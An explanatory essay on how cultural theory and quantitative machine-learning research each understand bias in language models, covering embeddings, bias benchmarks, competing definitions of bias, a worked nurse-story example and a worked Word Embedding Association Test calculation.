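# Cultural theory and machine learning in the study of language model bias

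## Two literatures on bias in language

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. This ability lets it write, translate, summarise and answer questions. The text contains people's prejudices, and language models reproduce many of them, for instance by associating nurses with women or engineers with men. Quantitative bias research here means the work of researchers in machine learning and language processing who, since about 2016, have measured such patterns with tests, scores and statistics. Cultural theory means the older work of critics and theorists of media, culture and literature, who began in the 1950s to explain how texts and images portray groups of people and whose interests the portrayals serve.

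The two literatures now use some of the same words. Underwood, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Culture, Theory, Data*, suggested that "bias" and "model" may be becoming a common language between quantitative and qualitative disciplines. But two fields can use the same word to mean different things, and telling whether they do takes some knowledge of both.

### How developers build and test a language model

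Language models are trained on a corpus, a collection of texts. According to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, most developers draw on the Common Crawl, a series of partial monthly snapshots of the open web that leans heavily towards English. A common filter then discards documents that are improbable under a small model trained on Wikipedia. This removes a good deal of writing in minority dialects and leaves mostly neutral, semi-formal prose in Standard American English. People have therefore made choices about whose language to include before the model learns anything.

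A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate with it. A program learns these lists from text, without being given definitions, by adjusting them until words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The differences between lists also capture relations between words. For example, subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examines an embedding with 300 numbers per word, learned from Google News articles. Today's language models also begin by turning words, or fragments of words, into lists like these, and then modify each list according to the words around it.

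In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers. Developers train it on instructions paired with good replies, or ask people which of two replies is better and train the model towards the preferred one, or have a model criticise and rewrite its own replies against a list of written principles. The group of people comparing replies can be small. Ziems and colleagues mention one preference dataset for which Peking University hired 28 annotators.

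Researchers usually test a model for bias by asking it the same question more than once and changing only the group. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a school is hiring a mathematics teacher. The tester asks whether the school should hire Mary, asks again with James in her place, and compares how often the model answers yes. The tester can also put both names in one question and make the model choose, then swap the order to control for any tendency to choose the first option. The prompt says nothing about either candidate's ability, so a steady preference must come from the names. Marcuzzi and colleagues score this preference as a "parity gap", which is the probability that the model favours the stereotypical or historically advantaged option minus the probability that it favours the other one, averaged over all the prompts.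 A score of 0 means parity, and a score of 1 or −1 means a complete preference.

The wording of a question strongly affects how much bias a model shows. On a set of paired sentences about gender, one stereotypical and one not, a 70-billion-parameter model had a gap of about 0.09 when it judged each sentence alone and 0.82 when it had to choose between them. The two formats no longer differed significantly once a prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. The preference also did not always run against women, since the models tended to choose the woman when they had to decide whom to place in an advantageous situation. It is therefore risky to quote a bias score without the question used to measure it.

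### Cultural theory from Barthes to Black feminist criticism

The French critic Roland Barthes gave one of the founding examples in *Mythologies* (1957). On a cover of the magazine *Paris Match*, a young Black soldier in French uniform salutes, presumably to the flag. Barthes argued that the picture also conveys that France is a great empire whose subjects all serve it gladly, whatever their colour. The photograph does this without making a false statement or insulting anybody. Barthes called this second layer of meaning myth. Myth presents something historical and open to dispute, here the empire, as a plain fact.

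Some of Barthes's vocabulary came from engineering. Underwood and colleagues, following the historian Bernard Geoghegan, write that the information theory of the 1940s and 1950s prepared readers for structuralism, the view that everything in culture, from speech sounds to food, works as a system of signs. They add that its ambitions could long be seen in the work of Barthes and the philosopher Michel Foucault. Ideas were therefore passing between computing and cultural theory half a century before quantitative research on bias began.

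In the United States, George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, used counts to study television drama. From the late 1960s, his team recorded samples every year, and coders noted each character's sex, age, race and occupation, as well as who committed violence and who suffered it. Surveys then compared heavy and light viewers to see whose picture of the world was closer to television's. Quantitative methods therefore do not distinguish one literature from the other.

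Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) examined a much larger body of writing, made up of European scholarship, travel books, novels and official reports about the Middle East and Asia. Said argued that together these texts produced "the Orient" as Europe's backward opposite, and that this supposed knowledge helped Europeans to rule. He took the term "discourse" from Foucault, meaning a group of statements that gives people a language for talking about a subject and limits what they can sensibly say about it. Two colonial officials might disagree completely about a policy while both writing of "the Oriental" as a single type with a known character. Said was interested in such regularities across thousands of texts, which correcting any one false sentence would not remove.

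British work of this kind was centred in Birmingham, where Stuart Hall, a Jamaican-born theorist, helped Richard Hoggart found the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies in 1964. Hall recalled in *Race, Culture, and Communications* (1992) that cultural studies did not yet exist as a field. American behavioural research dominated the study of the media in the 1950s and 1960s, and much of it examined whether a message changed an individual's opinion or vote. In *The Rediscovery of "Ideology"* (1982), Hall argued that the most dramatic break in the history of media research came when this mainstream declined and a critical approach took over. Critical researchers asked how the media came to define what the issue was.

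Ideology is the central term of that approach. In *Signification, Representation, Ideology* (1985), Hall reworked the ideas of the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who saw ideologies as systems of representation, meaning the concepts, images and stories through which people make sense of their society and their place in it. People hold an ideology in common, mostly without noticing, and it tends to make an existing distribution of power look natural. The idea overlaps with discourse, but writers who say "ideology" usually want to draw attention to a dominant group's interests. Hall's own example was the word "coloured". In the Jamaica of his youth it set him apart from people who counted as black; in England it meant black. Its meaning depended on the terms it was contrasted with in each place. An embedding also derives a word's numbers from its surroundings, which is one reason the two literatures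 look well suited to each other. But an embedding records only which words occur near each other, while Hall wanted to know who gained from the classification.

Feminist critics made related arguments about gender. Laura Mulvey argued in *Visual Pleasure and Narrative Cinema* (1975) that Hollywood film invites every spectator to look at women from a man's position, and Gaye Tuchman applied Gerbner's phrase "symbolic annihilation" to the near-absence of women from American media. Black feminists objected that "women" in such criticism often meant white women. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw discussed a suit against General Motors in which the court refused to consider the plaintiffs as Black women. The company had hired white women, so the court saw no sex discrimination. A bias test that swaps men for women, and separately swaps white names for Black ones, can miss harm to Black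 women in the same way. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote of "controlling images", stereotypes of Black women that circulate through literature, news and television and help justify their oppression.

### Quantitative bias research since 2015

A historian did quantitative research on bias some months before its usual starting date of 2016. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained an embedding on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. He subtracted "he" from "she" to get a direction running from male words to female ones, then removed that direction from every word. Before this, the neighbours of "she" included "lady", "bubbly", "ditzy" and "teacher". Afterwards, "guy" rose from the 1,826th nearest word to about the sixth, and "professor" replaced "teacher". Schmidt thought this last change might reflect which instructors get called "professor",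 and he invited readers who knew theory to criticise him.

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who credit Schmidt with finding the bias independently, published their paper in July 2016. Their embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A month later, a team from Princeton and Bath circulated a draft that adapted a psychological test of unconscious association and argued more broadly that embeddings absorb the whole range of human prejudice. Schmidt's reply, *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), was sceptical of the larger claims. He pointed out that an embedding is a compressed table of which words occur together, and that such a table cannot prove a theory of meaning by itself. That seems right, and it also applies to his own experiment.

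Researchers soon moved on from embeddings to working systems such as machine translation and sentiment analysis. They then built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items that anyone can run on a new model. CrowS-Pairs appeared in 2020, StereoSet in 2021, and BBQ, which tests for stereotyped answers to questions about ambiguous situations, in 2022. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers and found that few engaged with scholarship outside language processing.

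More recent work covers more languages and cultures. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) collects findings that Arabic language models favour Western entities, that models' stated values resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies, and that models repeat stereotypes in many languages, sometimes with invented scientific support. But language-processing researchers still mostly treat bias as a distorted portrayal that comes from skewed training data, according to *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026).

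### Constructs, measures and harms

Researchers cannot observe bias directly, just as they cannot observe intelligence or social class directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' vocabulary for this problem into machine learning. A construct is the abstract thing a study wants to measure, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into a number, such as recording income. Validity is the degree to which the measure captures the construct. Income is an acceptable proxy for socioeconomic status, but it leaves out wealth, education and occupation.

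The practical side of measurement can also fail. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money as a result. In a bias test, the construct might be stereotyping, and the operationalisation might be the share of stereotypical sentences that a model prefers. Whether that share captures stereotyping is a question of validity, which a larger sample cannot settle.

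Bias researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. Ziems and colleagues cite models that recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. A system causes representational harm when it demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that the group exists. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate turned two sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

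*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation to Solon Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented it that December in a keynote that Gizmodo (2017) reported. Her comparison, which the blog greentfrapp reproduces, describes harms of allocation as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and harms of representation as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise. Cultural theorists had been working on harms of representation since Barthes.

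### Three senses of bringing the literatures together

Calls for cooperation are common. In *Why an Age of Machine Learning Needs the Humanities* (Public Books, 2018), Ted Underwood proposed an alliance in which humanists criticise the mathematical models that shape culture and also use mathematics to study culture. Four years later, Underwood and colleagues added that cultural theory might guide the technology directly. A study of bias can bring the two literatures together in at least three ways, some considerably harder than others.

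The easiest is *borrowing*, in which a concept from cultural theory motivates a test that is then run as it would have been without the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that "actor" is treated as the default and "actress" as the exception. Their measure cannot capture that asymmetry, because it puts "he" and "she" at opposite ends of a line, and swapping the ends changes only the sign of the result. Borrowing can still help researchers decide where to look, but the results are not evidence for or against the theory. A citation alone proves even less. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which studies how models represent communities that straddle borders, cites Hall's *Representation*, but a reader would have to check whether any of its measurements would change if Hall were wrong.

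*Translation* requires more of the researcher, who states what the theory claims, decides what observable evidence would follow, and builds the measure from that evidence. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, work through the case of text that demeans social groups. They begin with a broad definition, then use research in linguistics and social psychology to narrow it to particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The score is the total number of times these patterns appear. After settling this, they decide whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will do the counting. Because the definition is separate from the procedure, a critic who has never trained a model can read the definition and object to it. Barthes would have objected that a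 caption one might write for his saluting soldier would score zero, because it compares nobody to an animal.

*Joint explanation* is the most demanding sense, because each literature has to account for part of a result that the other cannot explain alone. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a result that seems to call for it. When asked directly which gender goes with a role, models roughly matched survey answers in four countries. When asked to write a story or script with a protagonist in the same role, they shifted towards men by about half a step on the survey's rating scale, close to the 75 per cent male share that researchers have counted in film and television. These results make it hard to argue that the models lack the relevant knowledge, but they do not explain why film and television should be three-quarters male. Gerbner's successors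 have studied that question for decades, and answering it requires looking at studios, audiences and habits of storytelling. The match between the two figures also does not prove that the models learned the habit from scripts. The shift was significant in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers set the same non-American scenes in English. A joint explanation would have to account for that difference too, using evidence about both the corpus and the industries behind the stories in it, and either kind of evidence would have to be capable of refuting it.

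## What "bias" means in each literature

"Bias" came into English through the game of bowls, in which each ball is heavier on one side and so rolls in a curve. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) trace the word to an Old French term for a slant and note that it did not originally imply blame, though in everyday speech it now nearly always does. Statisticians and engineers often use it without blaming anybody, and cultural theorists have their own reasons for using or avoiding it.

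### Four senses of the word

In statistics, bias is the difference between the value a procedure gives on average and the true value. A researcher who wants the average height of a town's adults but measures only its basketball players will get too high a figure, however many players she measures. Statisticians write the bias of an estimate θ̂ of a quantity θ as E[θ̂] − θ, where E means the average over many repetitions. Under this definition, a procedure can be biased without harming anyone. Engineers also introduce bias deliberately. Each unit in a neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, typically multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias. Any program that learns from examples also needs a bias in the sense of a built-in preference about how to generalise, because countless rules fit the same examples equally well.

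Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 article brought the term into the ethics of computing, called a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes occasional random errors and systematic differences that are fair. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a model that offers flu vaccinations to older adults before younger ones. It always treats the age groups differently, but older people are at greater risk, so treating everybody alike would be less fair. Bias in this sense is a departure from a standard of fairness, which somebody has to choose and does not always state. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (2023) gives a common definition, that bias occurs when a model performs differently across social groups. This implicitly makes equal performance the standard, so a model that served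 every group equally badly would count as unbiased.

Most people outside these fields probably think of bias first as an individual's *prejudice*, a leaning for or against somebody based on an opinion formed in advance. Prejudice is a state of mind, and the people who label data for a model can have it. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets were offensive. Those who had first been told about possible dialect differences were significantly less likely to call tweets in African-American English offensive. A bias test records only what a language model writes, so it does not settle whether the model has anything like an attitude.

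Cultural theorists are usually concerned with the *perspective* a text has because of its author's place in society. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) repeats a story from Patricia Hill Collins about a child who sees a statue of a man defeating a lion. The child objects that everybody knows a man can't whip a lion, and the mother replies that a man made the statue. The sculptor need not have had anything against lions. Similarly, a broadcaster could give two parties equal airtime and still decide, by its choice of questions, that the election was about immigration. Stuart Hall and his colleagues wanted to explain that kind of decision, which measuring airtime would not detect.

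These senses differ most in whether and how the bias can be corrected. Better sampling can remove a statistical bias, a designer can bring a system closer to a standard of fairness, and a prejudiced person can give up the prejudice. But nobody can remove perspective from a text, because any rewritten version will have one too. A reader can only describe the perspective or compare the text with one written from a different perspective.

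Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from. *Preexisting* bias enters a system from society, *technical* bias comes from the way designers build it, and *emergent* bias appears when people put it to use. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) applies the scheme to language processing. A model that learns from text full of stereotypes acquires a preexisting bias, and a filter that throws out documents unlike Wikipedia adds a technical one. An experiment by Rao and colleagues, summarised in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025), may show emergent bias in language models that score job interviews. Changing the candidates' names to suggest a different caste or religion did not by itself alter the scores, but Indian candidates scored lower than British ones because of how they spoke. A bias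 towards British phrasing might do much more damage in Mumbai than in London. That bias presumably came from the training text, so one case can belong to more than one category. The scheme helps an engineer decide where to look for bias, but it does not define "unfairly".

### What surveys of the research have found

A field can use a word in several senses if each writer makes clear which one they mean, but Blodgett and colleagues found that many writers on bias did not. They reviewed 146 papers, all those they knew of up to May 2020 that analysed social bias in systems for processing written language. To find them, they searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", followed citations in both directions and checked the leading conferences by hand. For each paper, they recorded the harm the researchers gave as their reason for the work and the harm their technique measured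 or reduced.

In 16 per cent of the papers the motivation was vague or missing. In 32 per cent there was no apparent normative motivation, meaning that the researchers did not appeal to any idea of what is right or harmful and were often concerned with the system's accuracy instead. Allocational harms, such as unfair hiring, were among the stated reasons in 30 papers (21 per cent), but only four papers contained a technique for measuring or reducing them. Stereotyping was a stated reason in 50 papers, and 58 had a technique for it. Quite a few researchers justified their work by its imagined effects on tasks such as screening job applications, but then measured something else. Stereotyped associations between words may well lead to unfair hiring, but researchers need evidence that they do.

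Researchers also used "racial bias" to describe very different behaviour, and Blodgett and colleagues list three examples. In the first, an embedding placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In the second, programs that rate the emotion in a sentence gave different ratings when only the name changed. In the third, programs for detecting abuse rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first two concern text about Black people, while the third concerns text that Black people are likely to have written. A remedy for one might not help with the others.

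Deciding that a motivation is "vague" takes judgement, so other readers might have arrived at a figure somewhat above or below 16 per cent. The drop from 30 papers to four is harder to dispute, because anyone can check whether a technique concerns jobs or loans. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why, and to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, without citing effects on employment to make them seem urgent.

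In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi and colleagues covered far more papers but read far less of each. They collected 6,520 articles and conference papers on artificial intelligence that mention bias, and ran a topic model on the abstracts. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each document as a mixture of those groups. The method suggested 39 topics. They kept the 24 that stayed much the same over three runs, then discarded six as incoherent or irrelevant, which left 18.

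Several of the 18 topics have nothing to do with prejudice. Designers of search algorithms add a bias on purpose so that the program tries promising directions first. Designers of vision systems build in a preference for the centre of a picture because people tend to look there. In medical imaging, a "bias field" is a distortion that specialists correct in brain scans. Jarrahi and colleagues see two main conceptions of bias across the literature. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent divergence from accuracy, while in the sociotechnical one it is a departure from equal or fair outcomes for social groups that arises from the technology and its social setting together. They put only three topics under social and ethical bias, and one of those is mostly about online reviews and recommendations.

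Some of this variety follows from the method, since a search for a word collects every use of it. An engineer who corrects bias in brain scans is using the word in a different sense from someone who writes about racism. The checking stage is more telling. Two of the researchers judged separately whether each topic had to do with the concept of bias at all, and they agreed 75 per cent of the time.

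It is harder to say whether practice has improved since 2020. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in artificial intelligence, published over ten years at four leading conferences or groups of conferences. In 155 of them (82 per cent) they found no definition of bias apart from a mathematical one. Of these, 61 had examples in place of a definition, and the other 94 had only a formula or a score. By then more than 1,400 works had cited the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, but Ghosh and Wilson found just three papers with a definition that explicitly responded to its call. Their totals cover the whole decade, and they give two different counts of how many of the papers without a definition came out in its second half, so their review shows that the practice continued after 2020 but not whether it became less common. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language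 Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a neighbouring field, where two of 15 studies defined bias or a related term.

Bhandari surveyed 20 papers from 2025 about cultural bias, following the model of Blodgett and colleagues on a small scale, and concluded that this literature fails to define bias accurately or to explain fully why biased systems are harmful. In the summaries of individual papers, however, Bhandari credits most of them with some kind of definition. Sometimes that definition is only a drop in performance on non-Western material, which Ghosh and Wilson might well have counted as merely mathematical. The survey also cannot show whether definitions have become more common, because Bhandari did not sample papers at random but picked them for relevance until there were enough to analyse.

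### The argument that no corpus is neutral

Clearer definitions would largely satisfy Blodgett and colleagues, but not a theorist who thinks that any standard of neutrality is a mistake. The usual source for this view is *Situated Knowledges* (1988), by the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway. It argues that all knowledge comes from somebody in a limited position, and calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training data. The third of its eight claims is that artificial intelligence can never be "representative". Havens and colleagues (2020) use Haraway to argue that all language is biased.

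1. People write every text at some time and place and from some position in society, and this affects what they notice and what they take for granted.
2. Whoever builds a corpus chooses some texts over others, and then chooses how to filter and label them.
3. The texts available already reflect past inequalities, because many people could not write or publish, or nobody kept what they wrote. Much of what is missing is gone for good.
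4. Nobody has a complete record, free of any perspective, against which to check the selection.
5. Therefore no corpus is neutral, and none represents a whole culture, let alone humanity.

Klein and colleagues support the point about missing texts with the archives of slavery, where the surviving records are sparse and violent. One of them, the historian Jessica Marie Johnson, has borrowed the "null value", a database's marker for an empty entry, to hold a place for people whose stories nobody can recover. More data of the same kind would not fill such a gap. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to document the perspectives in the dataset they have instead of trying to build a representative one.

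It is hard to deny that authors have positions and that compilers make choices, but this does not show that a corpus cannot be representative. Pollsters also make choices, and they can still draw a sample that represents a particular population. In the same way, a random sample of the articles on English Wikipedia today represents English Wikipedia today. The stronger claim, that no corpus can represent a whole culture, depends on the missing texts, since nobody can sample letters that people never had the chance to write. Even if that claim is true, it does not follow that all corpora are equally partial. A corpus of novels by men and women has a perspective, but it leaves out less than a corpus of novels by men.

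Cultural theorists can also confuse two senses of "bias" as easily as engineers can. Havens and colleagues define biased language as language that creates or reinforces inequitable relations of power, harming some people and privileging others. But they call *all* language biased only because it records interpretations from a particular time, place and worldview. That makes language situated, but it takes a further argument to show that it is biased by their definition. A bus timetable, for example, also comes from a particular time and place, which is not enough to show that it oppresses anyone.

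Someone who wants to go on measuring can accept most of the argument and reply that measurement requires a declared standard, not a neutral one. If *p* is the share of a model's characters who belong to some group, and *r* is the researcher's chosen reference share, then *p* − *r* is the departure from that reference. Someone who rejects *r* can substitute another value without collecting new data. Haraway might not object. In the same essay that attacks the god trick, she calls for "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world", alongside the recognition that all knowledge has a history. Read this way, the essay gives researchers a reason to publish and defend *r*, but no reason to stop measuring.

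Murray-Rust and colleagues think the reply works only in some cases. When a bank's system refuses a loan, the law or a protected characteristic such as race provides an external standard. They argue that no such standard exists when someone asks a language model for a story or advice, so "biased" is shorthand for "biased relative to" something unstated. They borrow an example about websites that make people use their real names. A researcher can test whether such a policy affects some groups more than others, but the test doesn't establish what a real name is, who decides, or whether the site needs the rule at all. Murray-Rust and colleagues would rather ask about a model's "positionality", meaning the position from which its text comes. Many people shape that position in layers, through the corpus, the later training, a company's hidden instructions and the conversation itself.

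This is a fair description of open-ended writing. Researchers can still declare a standard for such writing, as long as they don't claim that the task supplied it.

### A hundred fictional nurses

Suppose somebody asks a model for 100 short stories, each with one nurse in it, and 88 of the nurses are women. If the stories are a fair sample of what the model writes in response to that request, the long-run share of women among its nurses is probably between 80 and 93 per cent. So far this is only a description. The table compares the count with four possible standards; the workforce figures are invented for the example.

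| Standard | Women expected per 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | +38 |
| Nursing workforce of country A (assumed) | 90 | −2 |
| Nursing workforce of country B (assumed) | 75 | +13 |
| Ideal chosen by a publisher of careers books | 70 | +18 |

The model is heavily biased if the standard is parity, which many bias scores use without discussion. Ghosh and Wilson quote a "normalised stereotype score" from Ranaldi and colleagues, which is min(*s*, 100 − *s*) / 0.5, where *s* is the percentage of stereotypical choices. If every female nurse counts as a stereotypical choice, this model scores 24. A model that made only 12% of the nurses women would also score 24, and only an even split would score the maximum of 100. The formula does not account for how many real nurses are women. Someone could defend parity by arguing that stories need not match real proportions and that readers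 learn from stories who can be a nurse, but that claim about the effects of fiction needs its own evidence.

Compared with the workforce of country A, the same stories show no detectable bias, because a difference of two could easily be chance. This standard also appears in the work of Blodgett and colleagues, who count language that misrepresents how social groups are distributed in the population as a representational harm. Choosing which workforce to use is difficult, because the model that passes in country A overstates the share of women in country B. Ghosh and Wilson note that work on gender and occupation often relies on American figures. A cultural theorist would add that schooling, pay and hiring produce the workforce itself. Stories that match it exactly may be accurate and still make its composition look natural, which is what Barthes meant by myth.

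The publisher in the last row wants 30 of every 100 nurses to be men, so that boys who read its books can imagine themselves in the job. This figure does not describe any existing workforce. The publisher would have to argue for it, but nobody will mistake it for a neutral fact.

The choice of standard can also change which model counts as less biased. Suppose that a second model makes 60 of its 100 nurses women. It is less biased than the first when measured against parity (10 away, compared with 38) but more biased when measured against the workforce of country A (30 away, compared with 2). A published ranking of models by bias therefore depends on a decision about how models should portray the world, whether or not its makers noticed making it.

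If prejudice is a state of mind, no version of the count shows that the model is prejudiced. The count also doesn't reveal much about perspective. A model could meet any of these targets while telling every story from the doctor's point of view, with a nurse who comes in only to hand over a chart. A close reader would see this within a few stories. Someone has to notice the pattern before a researcher can count it, for instance by recording whose thoughts each story reports.

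### Marking bias and leaving it in place

Researchers who find a departure from a standard usually want to reduce it, but archivists often do not. Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, built programs to find gender bias in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue without changing its text. They worked from 11,888 descriptions that five people had marked by hand. An "omission" mark means that a description leaves out somebody's identity or contribution, as when one names Laurencin, Apollinaire and Picasso in a group portrait but calls the other person only Picasso's "mistress". A "stereotype" mark means that a description reduces somebody to an expected role. The five people made 4,032 omission marks and 1,601 stereotype marks. More than half of the descriptions therefore have neither, so in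 practice these researchers did not treat all language as biased.

The researchers avoided large pretrained models because prejudices from the web might have mixed with those in the catalogue. They scored their simpler classifiers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a program's marks that are right with the share of the right marks it finds. The best versions reached 0.68 for omissions and 0.84 for stereotypes, while the human coders, compared with one another, averaged only about 0.43 for each. These scores don't show that the programs are better judges than people, because the researchers trained them on some of the coders' pooled marks and tested them against others. The low agreement between coders is more informative about the task, since experts working from the same written definitions often disagreed about where the bias was.

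The researchers then showed the marked descriptions to ten archivists, librarians and other heritage staff in a two-hour workshop. Some worried at first that the marks were meant to show which words to delete. A bias test might well flag a catalogue that identifies a woman only as "Mrs MacDonald", but one participant pointed out that without the "Mrs" she would lose what identity she has. Another had used such a title to work out who a woman in a painting was, and discovered that her money had helped pay for the couple's art collection. The group also found bias in the marking scheme itself. The coders had applied its mark for occupations to job titles but not to a woman's housekeeping.

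The participants never proposed removing bias from the catalogue. Old descriptions are evidence of how people once thought, and deleting the offensive ones would destroy part of the record of an injustice. The people concerned sometimes disagree about which term to use. One archivist had catalogued the papers of a person who used the name "Highland traveller". A present-day member of the same community asked the archive to replace the term, which is now derogatory, with "Gypsy Roma Traveller". The archivist was unsure whether to follow the wishes of the living community or keep the person's own words. The participants preferred to keep as many terms as possible and explain each one, though they admitted that this makes the descriptions clumsy to read.

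Ten people from a single university cannot represent every archive, and they have a duty to the past that most users of language models do not. Havens and colleagues suggest that their findings matter especially for search and summarising systems, which also describe information and help people find it. That seems right for a search engine that retrieves a Victorian letter, but less convincing for a program that drafts a job reference, where a stereotype has no value as evidence and may lose somebody a job.

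## Stereotypes as word associations and as a way of fixing difference

In quantitative bias research, a stereotype is usually an association. A text or a model contains the stereotype of the female nurse if it links "nurse" more closely with "she" than with "he". Cultural theorists start from what people do with stereotypes, such as keeping another group at a distance or justifying its low pay. The two approaches often identify the same sentences, but they can differ on compliments and on whether a stereotype in a model is a fault.

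### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known measure of stereotypes in embeddings comes from social psychology. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In the version about race, people first press one key for white faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. The experimenter then swaps the pairings. People tend to slow down after the swap, and psychologists take this as a sign that people associate white faces with pleasant things.

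In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) replaced reaction times with the similarity between words in an embedding. They called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They cite psychologists, linguists, economists and computer scientists, but no cultural theorists.

The test needs two sets of *target* words, X and Y, such as jobs that people associate with men and jobs that they associate with women. It also needs two sets of *attribute* words, A and B, such as male and female words. The calculation has three steps.

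1. Draw each word's list of numbers as an arrow from a common starting point. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both arrows.
2. The association score of a target word *w* is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B: *s*(*w*, A, B) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*).
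3. The effect size is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words: *d* = (mean *s* in X − mean *s* in Y) / SD.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (0, 1), and four jobs have the invented numbers in the table.

| Word | Numbers | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association score |
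|---|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |
| engineer | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| librarian | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| nurse | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The average score is 0.44 for the first two jobs and −0.44 for the last two, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.50, so the effect size, *d*, is about 1.76. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, and *d* cannot exceed 2 when the two sets are the same size.

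Caliskan and colleagues test whether such a result could be due to chance by shuffling the target words between the two sets and counting how often a shuffled split gives a bigger difference than the real one. Four words can form two pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns for this reason that a large effect size does not guarantee stronger statistical significance. The test is much more informative with eight words in each set, because there are then 12,870 possible splits.

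Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, the effect size would still be 1.76 if every score in the table were a tenth as large. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so a tiny but very consistent difference can look as serious as a large one. The effect size is also purely comparative, so a high value for white names and pleasant words might mean that Black names are close to unpleasant words, or that both sets of names are close to pleasant words and the white names are slightly closer.

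Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to an existing embedding trained on 840 billion words and word-like units from the Common Crawl. They reproduced every finding they tried from the psychological test. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment with people. For European-American and African-American names it was 1.41, compared with 1.17, and for male and female names with career and family words it was 1.81, compared with 0.72. They caution that the two sets of effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" of their test are words, not people. The same calculation detects a harmless preference for flowers and a harmful one for European-American names, so calling one of them a prejudice requires a reason from outside the test.

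Some of the associations the test detects also reflect facts about the world. In a related analysis, the gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. The pattern does not seem to depend much on the corpus. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports similar gender patterns in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, Twitter, news and the wider web.

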